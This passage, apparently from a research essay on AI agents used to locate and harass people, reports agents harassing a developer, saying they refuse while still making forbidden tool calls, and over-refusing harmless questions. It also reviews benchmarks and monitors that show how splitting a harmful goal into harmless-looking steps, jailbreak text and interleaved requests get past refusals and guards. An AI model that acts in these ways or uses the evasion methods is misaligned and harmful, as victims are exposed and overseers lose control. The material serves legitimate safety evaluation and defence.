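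There are reasons for doubt. The operator is anonymous and had a reason to play down any involvement. The file could be fake, and there are no logs of what the agent did outside GitHub, the site where the code is stored. 404 Media calls the agent "alleged" and notes that people had passed off their own activity as that of AI on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh's percentages are a careful personal judgement, so they don't settle the question.

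Whether the operator ordered the attack matters a good deal for prevention. A model could have refused such an order. If nobody gave one, there was no harmful request to refuse, so a safeguard would have had to stop the agent from deciding on its own to publish. The difference matters little to victims, as Shambaugh argues in an earlier post, because targeted harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace either way.

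About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw about the attack sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

The agent did not need to buy anything for this. Shambaugh's work was public, and the agent used a code-hosting site and a blog to damage his reputation, not to find his home. The operator reported switching between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which resembles the Adler case.

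### Why no case shows the whole chain

None of these cases shows an agent using data brokers, advertising and maps against one person from start to finish. Florence came closest in the services he used, but he connected them by hand. The cases come from a small set of prosecutions and published investigations, so such a case could exist in an unnoticed court file.

Separate evidence exists for some parts of the chain. Paleka and colleagues showed with volunteers that an agent can do the research, and real attackers have already used decomposition. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers split the work into small technical tasks that looked innocent and lied about their purpose. The campaign was not a chain of lawful steps, because breaking into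 computers is a crime.

A similar chain against a private person would be harder to notice. Federal investigators found the alerts on Florence's data website after searching his home and devices. Dadig talked publicly about his chatbot. The AI agent published its attack on Shambaugh under its own name, and the makers of the doxxing tools advertised them on a forum that researchers could read. Someone who quietly used an agent to find one woman would give outsiders none of these clues.

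The victim may not be able to supply them either. Barnett (2026) notes in *Doxxing Safety Pt I* that people who expose others' private details can often do so with legal, accessible methods. Adler could show the police a message, but she would have no reason to tell them to look for an AI agent.

Even after an arrest, it may be unclear how a suspect found someone's address. *On social media, he saw a woman he’d never met* (Komando, 2026) describes a man whom police in Batavia, Illinois, caught near a woman's home at night in August 2026. Police said he had seen her on social media, then "researched them and found their address". He could have used a people-search site, a property record, a chatbot or an agent. Komando suggests people-search sites, but the police statement she quotes does not name any source, and her article recommends its sponsor's data-removal service.

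Prosecutors often don't need to prove how a defendant got an address to win a conviction, because the US federal cyberstalking law depends on what he intended, what he did and how it affected the victim. Court records also appear late. Florence created his first chatbot in about September 2023, and the agreed statement describing it reached the court 19 months later, in April 2025. With a similar delay, the first detailed records of agents misused in late 2026 would appear in mid-2028.

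Such cases may also be rare. Florence knew his victims, and Dadig met many of his at gyms. Police in Kent, Washington, told reporters in August that most stalking follows a bad breakup, and a former partner often knows the victim's home, workplace and friends already. An agent is most useful to someone who has lost track of the victim, as Varga had, or who never knew her.

The lack of a public case cannot settle how rare they are. Suppose that one case in 100 became public with the agent's role described, a figure chosen only for illustration. If there had been 100 such cases, the chance that none had come to light would be

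0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

With 500 cases, the chance would fall below 1%. On that assumption, the absence of a known case would be good evidence that there haven't been many hundreds, but there could still have been several dozen.

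## Refusing single requests and what misuse tests show

If Varga's agent had declined his request, the rest of the chain would not have happened. In the profiling studies, some models refused to investigate a named person and others went ahead, but the researchers were mainly interested in what the agents could find. Other teams have built tests to measure what agents refuse, and the results depend heavily on how much of the harmful goal a single request reveals.

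### What each check can see

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests and rewarding replies that decline them. The trained model then complies or refuses based on its current context, which includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the results of earlier tool calls. When Varga's agent is about to send the message, the context includes the address report, the map, the choir posts and the advertisement. It doesn't include the fact that Adler stopped answering Varga unless he mentions it, and it normally includes nothing from his other sessions.

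A guard model is a separate, usually smaller model that labels text as safe or unsafe. In the simplest setup, it reads each request before the main model does. If it receives only "find Ruth Adler's current address", it has to label the request based on those five words alone.

A check before each tool call can also use the session so far and the proposed call, as in *ToolSafe*. The *ToolSafe* guard, TS-Guard, judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call results from someone else's attack (such as instructions hidden in a web page), and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. In training, each correct judgement earned a third of the available reward.

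When TS-Guard flags a call, the software around it passes the warning to the agent, which can choose a different action. With GPT-4o as the agent, this raised the refusal rate for openly harmful requests from 62.5% to 94.3%. Ending the session whenever the guard flagged a call raised the rate slightly more, to 96.6%, but also stopped a good deal of legitimate work. In one set of tests with planted instructions, the agent finished 18.9% of its legitimate tasks when it received feedback and 2.8% when a warning ended the session.

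TS-Guard also raises false alarms. Its published accuracy and recall imply that, when controversial calls count as unsafe, it flagged about 95 of 206 safe steps (46%) in one collection of agent sessions. In two other collections, it flagged about 4% and 7% of the safe steps. The first collection was built around malicious requests, so some of those 95 steps may have been harmless parts of a harmful task, where a warning would be reasonable.

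Guards designed for chat do worse when the danger is not in the user's words. Qwen3Guard, for example, caught 85% of the unsafe tool calls in the collection built around malicious requests. It caught fewer than 8% in the other two collections, where the danger came mainly from planted instructions or from the tools themselves.

The *ToolSafe* experiments did not include goals that a user had split into harmless pieces. By Varga's third call, TS-Guard would have received the request, the address report and the map query. All three would look ordinary, so the extra information might not change its verdict.

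### Company rules and home addresses

AI companies also set rules for their customers. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit attempts to aggregate, monitor, profile or distribute people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy prohibits tracking someone's physical location without consent, and Google's 2024 generative AI policy prohibits tracking or monitoring people without consent.

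Adler did not consent, so Varga's project as a whole conflicts with all three policies. His individual requests are harder to classify. He could argue that an address anyone can buy is not private, and that looking it up once is not tracking. A company can ban him if it discovers what he did, but its policy prevents the lookup only if the model or a monitor applies the policy when he makes the request.

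Sherman describes a test in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, showed little restraint. The technology site Futurism reported in December 2025 that it had given Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them and current work addresses for four others. Screenshots showed that at least some of the home addresses came from a data broker.

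Sherman then asked four other chatbots himself (Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI) for "someone's home address", and all four refused. But he gave no name, so the chatbots had nobody to look up. His test shows how they respond to a general request, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do with a real name and a search tool.

Sherman also asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find a home address. Both described public records and people-search sites, and both warned against stalking. Gemini named particular sites at once, whereas ChatGPT named ten only after he asked for them. He considers ChatGPT's answer slightly better because it requires one more step from the user.

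Sherman's case against giving out addresses is stronger than his case against explaining how to find them, because a stalker needs the address itself. Anyone can find a list of people-search sites with a search engine, as Sherman acknowledges, and people in Adler's position also need such a list so they know which sites to ask to remove their addresses.

### When the user states the goal

Refusal works best when a user says openly what he wants. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested such requests with 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including harassment, fraud and cybercrime. Each task required the agent to use two to eight simulated tools, which returned prepared results, so no agent could email or pay a real person.

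Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the requests, GPT-4o 48.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2%, and the largest Llama 3.1 model 88.3%. The agents almost never refused harmless tasks on the same topics, so the models that refused often were not simply avoiding the subject. But a standard text for tricking chatbots, slightly adapted for agents, cut Claude's refusal rate to 16.7% and GPT-4o's to 13.6%.

These models are more than two years old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The method remains useful because it measures refusals separately from how much of each task the agent completed. An agent that fails to harass someone because it mistypes an address has not refused, and a better model might succeed. Andriushchenko and colleagues searched every message for a refusal, because an agent sometimes declined only after using several tools.

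### Refusing in words and still making the call

An agent's written refusal may not protect anyone if the agent has already attempted the forbidden tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) studied how often agents do both. They gave six models imitation tools holding sensitive records in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and asked for data that the models were not supposed to retrieve.

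In some runs, the system prompt told the model to verify that each action was authorised and to explain its refusal if a request seemed to break privacy rules. In 219 of these runs, about 5%, the model refused in writing but still attempted a forbidden tool call. Every model did this at least once. The problem was worst for GPT-5.2 under a different prompt, which encouraged tool use. It refused in writing 266 times but still attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those cases (79%). The corresponding figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

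Cartagena and Teixeira judged the refusal from the final reply, so in some cases the model may have made the call first and refused after seeing the result. Which came first would make little difference to Adler, because once the agent has ordered the report, the people-search site has sold her address, and Varga may be able to read it in the session's log even if the final message is a refusal.

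The system prompt had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with neutral instructions and 73% when the prompt stressed safety. Claude's figure rose from 80% to 95%. A business that builds a product on one of these models can therefore make it much safer, or much less safe, by changing a few sentences. Most of Claude's 80% came from the 74% of runs in which it used no tools at all. In runs where they did use a tool, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

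The researchers also tried software that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted those calls about as often as before, but their replies contained less personal data. This supports placing the block outside the model, where it works even if the model's judgement fails.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) looked more closely at the decision to make a call. They tested seven small open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant web page. About a third of the calls the models made for these requests came with a written refusal. In some cases, training a model to refuse in text also reduced its harmful calls, but did not eliminate them.

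They then rewrote parts of the requests to see which part influenced the models most. Replacing the requested action with a neutral one changed the rate of calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for replacing the topic. If larger models behave similarly, Adler would be less protected, because "find" is already a neutral action and her name is an ordinary topic.

Access to tools can also change how a model treats a rule it seems to understand. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) told two open-weight models that no transfer could exceed $1,000 and that they could not split a payment to get round the limit. Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rule when it could only write, but with a payment tool it broke the rule or tried to in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on the situation.

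In one example, a model without tools refused a request to transfer $2,000. When it had a payment tool, it responded to the same request by making two transfers of $1,000, although the user had not suggested splitting the payment. This is a single example from an older model, but it supports the concern that an agent may, without being told to, split a task into steps that each look acceptable.

### When the goal is spread over several steps

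*AgentHarm* put the whole malicious request into one message. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 356 tasks with more complicated situations, set in a sealed copy of an office with working tools, including a web browser, a file system and a messaging program. Some users were malicious. Others had innocent goals, but an unsafe shortcut was available or a simulated colleague tried to manipulate the agent.

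The researchers counted unsafe behaviour only in tasks where the agent got far enough to encounter the danger. The rate in those tasks ranged from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini. In about 40% of tasks, the agent never got that far, usually because it got stuck on a website or misused a tool. As a share of all tasks, the rates were therefore about 30% and 41%.

These rates come from a language model that read each session and counted unsafe attempts as well as completed actions. A program that checked only for actual damage, such as a deleted file or a leaked document, gave o3-mini a rate of 32% instead of 73%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agents often lost track of long interactions and took steps that were safe individually but caused harm together.

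In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that weakness by rewriting 365 harmful tasks as conversations of two to seven messages. On the resulting benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, attack success rates rose by an average of 16 percentage points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose the most, by 27 points. GPT-5.2's rose by 14 points to 51%, and DeepSeek V3.2's by 9 points to 89%.

Only about 30% of the conversations split up the harmful task. The rest kept it whole and concealed it in other ways, so the average doesn't measure the effect of splitting alone. But the two approaches worked about equally well, with success rates between 68% and 74% depending on the variant.

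Li and colleagues also tested a defence called ToolShield. Before an agent starts work with a new tool, it tries the tool in a sealed environment, observes what can go wrong and writes down the lessons. Adding those lessons to the agent's instructions reduced attack success in the longer conversations by 30% on average. This approach suits tools that can do obvious damage, such as deleting files. An agent that practised on a people-search site would see the site return an accurate address, as it is meant to.

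### DecompBench

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, designed their benchmark, DecompBench, around decomposition. They wrote 101 templates for harmful tasks and developed them into 253 tasks, each with a series of steps that depend on each other. Seven models attempted every task both as a single harmful request and as a series of smaller requests, six on average, given one at a time.

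The team cleared the agent's memory after each of the smaller requests, as though the user had opened a new account. Files and database entries remained in place, so later steps could build on earlier ones. A task counted as complete only if it passed every check on the final result, such as whether a particular record had changed. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Refused when whole | Refused when split | Completed when whole | Completed when split |
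|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Six of the seven models refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. They fully succeeded on at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, compared with 42.7% to 68.3% of the split ones. The seventh model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused so few whole tasks that a user would often not have needed to split them.

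The refusal rates for split tasks make the models look more alert than they were, because declining any one piece counted as refusing the task. If a task has six pieces and each refusal is independent, a 16.6% refusal rate for tasks corresponds to a rate for single pieces of

1 − (1 − 0.166)^(1/6) ≈ 3%.

Three guard models gave similar results. They read each of the 1,522 pieces on its own and labelled about 97% of them harmless. A person who checked a sample of 150 agreed with nearly all of the labels, so the pieces really did look harmless when read separately. This kind of failure is to be expected given Glukhov and colleagues' theorem, which limits what a filter on single answers can guarantee.

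Refusals account for few of the agents' failures on split tasks. Depending on the model, 68% to 97% of those failures came from errors such as malformed commands or misread files. More competent agents might therefore complete more of the harmful tasks, but the table shows that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol completed fewer split tasks than the smaller models from the same companies, and refused more often. Kothamasu and colleagues reviewed the sessions and attribute the two larger models' failures to overthinking.

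The team also tested a small Llama model modified not to refuse requests. It attempted every whole task but completed none. That explains why an attacker would split a task for a stronger model instead of using a weak one that doesn't refuse. The weakness of models without safeguards offers protection only until they become more capable.

Two other studies support this conclusion. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) showed that agents usually complete a harmful action when it comes at the end of a chain of harmless-looking tool calls. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can succeed at a harmful task more often by dividing it among several models than by using any one of them.

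### How far these tests apply to tracking people

Thirteen of DecompBench's 101 templates involve personal targeting and harassment, such as exposing an employee's private details, identifying a whistleblower or collecting material for blackmail. Splitting the tasks reduced refusals in this category and the benchmark's seven others. But the agents worked with an organisation's internal systems, such as databases, file storage and staff chat, and did not buy reports from data brokers or place advertisements.

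*MCP-SafetyBench* comes closer in its choice of tools. It connects agents to real services through the Model Context Protocol, and its five areas include web search and location navigation. Its tasks cover attacks on the services, the software that runs the agent, and the user, but not cases where the user wants to track someone else.

The difference in tools could affect the results in either direction. An agent might refuse even less often when asked to order a report from a people-search site, because that is an ordinary purchase, while changing records in a company database without permission is suspicious in itself. But a commercial site may require a login, a payment or proof of identity, any of which could stop the agent even if the model doesn't refuse.

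DecompBench's whole tasks also differ from Varga's request. The team made sure each task was plainly malicious, which helps explain why most models refused about nine in ten. Varga asks his agent to find a former colleague and get her attention. Models would probably refuse such a mild request less often, even though he never splits it.

In one respect, the benchmark is harder for the models than the Adler case would be. Varga's agent does everything in one session, so its model still has the address and the choir posts when it writes the message. DecompBench's agents no longer had access to the earlier steps and could not have connected them. Their low refusal rates came from models that saw only one piece at a time, so they don't show how often a model would detect the pattern if it saw all of them.

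A more direct test could use mock versions of a people-search site, a map and an advertising platform, all filled with fictional residents. It would also need to pair each stalking request with a similar harmless one, as Zhou and colleagues' benchmark does, so that a model could not get a perfect score by refusing to look anyone up.

### What refusal is worth

A refusal is most useful against people who say what they want. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement in OpenAI's February 2026 report openly asked ChatGPT to edit reports about a campaign of intimidation. Refusing such a request makes the user rephrase it, lie, find another model or do the work without one. Some people will give up, particularly those acting on impulse, but none of these experiments measured how many.

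Suppose that one dangerous user in ten states his purpose, and that the model refuses 90% of those who do. The model then stops

0.1 × 0.9 = 9%

of dangerous users on their first attempt. Even perfect refusal of stated goals would raise this only to 10%. To stop more of them, the model would have to refuse people who have given no sign of meaning harm. If one address request in 200 comes from someone dangerous, a model that refuses them all turns away 199 other people for each dangerous one. These proportions are invented, because nobody has published the real ones.

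Models already refuse some requests when refusing does little good. *ToolSmith* (2026), which describes a system for agents that search with text and images, included questions about who was in a photograph or where a researcher worked. GPT-5 declined such questions even when the answer was a fact about a public figure that was widely available online. As a result, it scored lower than much smaller models on some of the tests.

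Extra guards can also make agents less useful for legitimate work. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against manipulative users, tried a guard that checked an agent's actions against policy. With the guard, Claude Opus 4.8's average score for legitimate work fell from 88.6% to 74.1%. The agent also handed over 19 conversations before the user had attempted anything harmful, compared with one without the guard.

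How much a refusal hinders a stalker depends on what he could do without the agent. If he wants one address, he can buy it himself in a few minutes for a few dollars. If he wants the kind of dossier that Paleka and colleagues' agent produced, the alternative may be 30 hours of his own work or a private investigator who asks questions. So refusing to compile a full profile of a private person hinders him more than refusing a single lookup. It also hinders lawful users more, such as an heir tracer with a difficult case, but fewer of them need so much detail about someone's life.

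A model can also ask the user for a reason before it decides. When Sherman asked ChatGPT where to find an address, it offered more specific help if he explained why he wanted it. Varga could lie and say that he had court papers to deliver. The agent could not check this, and it might well order the report. But his answer would then be part of the session, and the advertisement would be inconsistent with delivering court papers.

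## Monitoring a whole agent session

A trajectory-level monitor can detect that kind of contradiction because it reads both the stated purpose and the advertisement. It might also catch the split tasks that agents accepted piece by piece in tests by Kothamasu and colleagues. How much it helps Adler depends on whether it flags the session before Varga reaches her. The company running it also has to consider how many innocent users it interrupts.

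### What a monitor reads, when it judges and how it scores

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by three choices. Its view is the part of the session it reads. Its cadence is the set of points at which it gives a judgement. Its scoring function turns what it has read into a number, in their tests from 1 (harmless) to 10 (clearly malicious). The company sets a threshold θ, and the monitor flags the session at the first point where the score reaches it:

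t* = min{t ∈ C : σ_t ≥ θ}.

Here C is the set of messages at which the monitor assigns a score, and σ_t is the score at message t. If no score reaches θ, the monitor does not flag the session and t* is infinite.

Suppose a monitor reads everything in Varga's session so far and judges each call just before the agent makes it. Its scores, invented here, might be 2 for the people-search order, 2 for the map query, 3 for the profile search, 6 for the advertisement and 9 for the message. A threshold of 8 would flag the message, and a threshold of 5 would flag the advertisement. To flag the people-search order, the company would have to lower the threshold to 2, which would also stop nearly every solicitor and reunion organiser who uses the service.

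A monitor can read the whole session, only the user's messages, or only the agent's actions. The system in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reads the model's internal states while the session is still running. Monitors in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) generally caught less misuse when they could not read the agent's written reasoning, probably because it is hard to tell from a single click what the agent is trying to do.

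Giving a monitor more context can also increase false alarms. In *SafetyDrift*, a language model that judged one step at a time caught 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe sessions. When it also had three steps of context, it caught 57.9% but wrongly flagged 47.1%. The test was small, so the gain in detection could be due to chance.

The cadence affects the cost. A monitor that rereads the conversation at every message of a 72-message session has to process

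72 × 73 / 2 = 2,628

messages in total, compared with 72 for a monitor that reads each message once. Doubling the length of the session roughly quadruples the reading.

### DecomposedHarm and the sequential monitors

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues tested this approach on split tasks in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). Their dataset, DecomposedHarm, has 4,639 entries. According to Pramod and colleagues, the part that deals with agents has 582 harmful goals and 583 ordinary tasks. Each harmful goal is split into three to thirteen harmless-looking requests, typically seven. Chen's team adapted these goals from *AgentHarm*, had people check the results, and marked the request at which each goal became achievable.

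After each request, their sequential monitor uses all the user's requests so far to estimate the probability that the user has a harmful goal. It halts the conversation once that probability passes a threshold. The team tried ten models as the monitor. A small model with a carefully written prompt, plus either worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step, did better than reasoning models and cost much less.

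Newer models also detect these tasks well. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.94 for GPT-5-mini and 0.84 for the larger GPT-5.4 on DecomposedHarm's 700 test entries. The F1 score combines the share of harmful cases a monitor catches with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

A user might try to hide a series of harmful requests by mixing in unrelated ones, and Chen's team found that this made the pattern harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 50% chance of a harmless request between each harmful request and the next. With Google's Gemma 4 model as the monitor, the detection rate fell in every configuration, but only by 1 to 5 percentage points, so Varga would gain little by asking for recipes between his searches.

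Pramod and colleagues also reran the original prompts on Gemma 4. The prompts with worked examples gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless sessions, so no threshold could bring their false-positive rate down to 10%. This does not refute the earlier result, because the two teams used different transcripts and settings, but it does mean a company would have to test a prompt on its own traffic before relying on it.

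Their results support the claim that small models can do this work. A monitor with two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, separated harmful split tasks from harmless ones well. Asking for longer reasoning was often wasteful. With one model, it multiplied the monitor's output by 38 to 113 and made detection slightly worse on all four prompts. With Gemma 4, it increased output by a similar factor and improved detection slightly.

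### The harm window

DecomposedHarm contains the user's requests but not the agent's replies, and its scoring gives full credit for flagging the first request of a harmful series. Pramod and colleagues wanted to know whether a monitor could recognise when the agent began to do harm, so they had Gemma 4 write the agent's replies and simulate its tools. This produced about 6,200 transcripts, which include 1,165 harmful and harmless task series, 582 harmful series with unrelated requests mixed in, and 1,644 sessions in which the agent refuses partway through. Another 2,828 involve prompt injection, in which an outsider plants an instruction in material the agent reads.

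One session has 72 messages, numbered from 0 to 71. The user first asks about an invented company's staff portal. The agent then drafts an official-looking email and opens a new email account. At message 25 it commits to sending the deceptive email to employees. Some reply with passwords, which the agent uses to log in. At message 67 it announces that it will send confidential financial information to an outsider, and at message 68 it does so.

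Pramod and colleagues call the stretch from message 25 to message 68 the harm window. It opens at E, the agent's first commitment to any concretely harmful action, and closes at O_exec, the tool call that carries out the user's overall goal. Their measure gives a monitor one point for a harmful session if its first flag falls inside the window and nothing otherwise:

credit = 1 if E ≤ t* ≤ O_exec, and 0 if not.

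A flag at message 14, when the agent drafts the email, gets no credit because the agent may never send it. Nor does a flag at message 71, because the outsider already has the information. The aim is to get the highest average credit while flagging no more than 10% of harmless sessions. By contrast, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) measures delay as the fraction of a harmful conversation that passes before the alarm, so an alarm on the first message scores best.

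### Good detection, poor timing

The team tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were language models with different prompts and three were guard models. The usual measure of such monitors is AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every harmful session above every harmless one gives 1. AUC does not depend on the threshold, how common misuse is, or when the peak occurs.

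The table gives results for four Gemma 4 monitors on the split tasks. The last four columns show the percentage of harmful sessions with each outcome, at thresholds that the team set using separate harmless sessions.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Flagged before window | Flagged in window | Flagged after window | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 0.904 | 43.5 | 33.4 | 1.4 | 21.6 |
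| The overall intent of the session so far | 0.960 | 88.8 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| The agent's latest action, given the session so far | 0.952 | 74.0 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Quotations that another model call picked from the session | 0.953 | 52.0 | 37.8 | 1.9 | 8.3 |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. It flagged almost 94% of harmful sessions, but fewer than 4% inside the window. When the team chose each monitor's threshold in hindsight for the best timing, the four monitors flagged 33%, 17%, 43% and 50% of harmful sessions inside the window. Almost all the badly timed flags came too early.

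Some of those early flags would be useful. The monitor that judged overall intent often flagged the user's request one message before the agent committed to it. Moving such flags to the agent's next message raised that monitor's best result from 17% to 41%. Pramod and colleagues also examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email or profiling a private person from public pages. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a clear mistake. The low timing scores therefore depend a good deal on where they decided harm begins.

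The choice of what to judge mattered even more for prompt injection. The monitor that rated the agent's latest action had an AUC of 0.985, while the one that rated the session's overall intent had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. The harmless sessions also contained the planted instruction, which the agent ignored, so their text looked as suspicious as the text of the harmful sessions.

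When the agent refused, the intent monitor also wrongly gave the refusal message itself a high score, between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 with most models, apparently because a refusal mentions the danger. Monitors that judged actions seldom made this mistake, but with most models they still flagged between 28% and 48% of these sessions because of earlier steps. A reviewer would then spend time on a session in which the agent was about to refuse.

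*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) found similar timing problems in agents that write code. A monitor with 847 fixed rules flagged 86% of the sessions in which an agent went beyond its task. Only 23% of those flags came within three steps after the violation began, about what random timing would produce. More than three-quarters of the monitor's alerts were on harmless code that came before any violation.

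The high AUC figures may not carry over to real traffic. One model wrote all the replies and tool results in Pramod and colleagues' transcripts, and another labelled where harm began on the split tasks. When a model from a different company labelled 40 of the sessions, the two labelling models chose exactly the same message in 27. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained a simple text detector that had an AUC of 0.999 on one synthetic collection but 0.52 on another collection of agent sessions. One of its clues was the number "2026", which appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones. Monitors not trained on a particular collection are less exposed to this problem, and one that Abbasi and colleagues tested did well on both collections.

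### When the address is the harm

Under Pramod and colleagues' labelling rules, it is harmful for an agent to take data it has no right to or to send harmful content to a real person, but not to read public information. People-search reports are sold openly, so the first clearly harmful step in Varga's session under these rules is probably the message. The window would open when the agent decides to write to Adler and close when it sends the message, so a flag on the map query would count as too early.

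Adler would say the harm starts much earlier, when Varga reads her address, because nobody can undo that. Flagging the message would keep it from reaching her, but Varga would still know where she lives. To keep the address from him, the monitor would have to act on the first call, when the session contains only her name and a request that many honest people make.

A monitor can sometimes predict harm from preparation alone. *PreAct-Bench* contains 1,000 short sequences of actions, in matched ethical and unethical pairs, and cuts off each unethical one before its first openly wrong step. Human judges predicted the outcome with an F1 score of 0.91, although this excludes the weakest judges. GPT-5.4 scored 0.82. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, the guard model that performed poorly on planted instructions in the *ToolSafe* tests, scored between 0.18 and 0.26.

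Monitors generally did worse when they saw less of the preparation. Reasoning models missed harmful series mostly because they trusted steps that looked official or judged each step in isolation. The scenarios were also easier than Varga's case, because they gave the monitor several steps that served a hidden aim, while his first call is a single purchase that could have dozens of innocent aims.

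The product's design could give a monitor more time. If the agent works in the background and shows Varga nothing until it has finished, the agent will have the address several steps before he does. The company could hold back both the report and any outgoing message until the monitor has checked all five planned calls. The evidence would then include the strange advertisement and the remark about Adler's new street.

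This would not work if Varga could watch each result arrive. It would also fail if he asked only for the address and did the rest himself, or put each step in a separate session.

### Ten million sessions

Even a monitor with good timing will raise mostly false alarms if very few users mean harm. Suppose an AI company handles 10 million agent sessions, and in 100 of them the user is trying to track or harass someone. These numbers are only an illustration, since the true share is unknown. A monitor with 90% recall flags 90 of the 100 abusive sessions. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags

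0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000

harmless sessions. Only about one flag in 1,100 is then correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the number of false alarms falls to about 1,000, and about one flag in 12 is correct.

The share of flags that are correct is the monitor's precision. If π is the share of sessions that are abusive, r the recall and f the false-positive rate,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

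When π is tiny, f matters far more than r. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would catch ten more abusive sessions, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would wrongly flag about 99,000 fewer harmless ones. Content moderation has the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong.

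Published tests of agent monitors don't reflect how rare abuse is in the ten-million-session example. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They calculated that if attackers hijacked only 2% of sessions, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. The rate of abuse in the ten-million-session example is 2,000 times lower than 2%.

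Pramod and colleagues allowed monitors to flag 10% of harmless sessions, which would produce a million false alarms here. Under a stricter limit of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and threat on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold. A monitor that gives its top score to more than 2% of harmless sessions cannot meet that limit, because no threshold can separate sessions with the same score.

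A rate of 0.01% is also hard to verify. Pramod and colleagues used 525 harmless sessions to measure false alarms on split tasks. Even if a monitor flagged none of them, its true rate could still be about 0.5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a company would need n harmless sessions without a single false alarm, where

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives n ≈ 30,000. They would also have to resemble the company's real traffic, including its most suspicious-looking honest users.

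Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of the "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. For a monitor that looks for stalkers, the hard negatives would come from process servers, heir tracers, and survivors checking what a former partner could find. These users would therefore receive many of the false alarms. A monitor with an average false-positive rate of 0.01% could still interrupt the same heir tracer every week.

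### Blocking, reviewing and asking

If the company ended every flagged session, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean ending about 1,100 harmless sessions for each abusive one, and a rate of 0.01% would mean ending about 11. Automatic blocking makes sense only if the benefit of stopping one abusive session outweighs the disruption to those other users. Many people would accept interrupting 11 harmless sessions to stop one stalker, but interrupting 1,100 is much harder to defend.

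Blocking a single call is less disruptive than ending the session. Process servers need addresses but have no reason to send coy messages, so the company could set a low threshold for blocking messages to a person the agent has just located and a higher one for blocking address searches. This would protect Adler from the message with little disruption to others, but it would not protect her address.

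Human reviewers could look at each flag before the company acts. Reviewing 100,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take more than 8,300 hours. If the 10 million sessions were one day's traffic, the company would need over 1,000 full-time reviewers. With 1,000 false alarms, it would need about 11.

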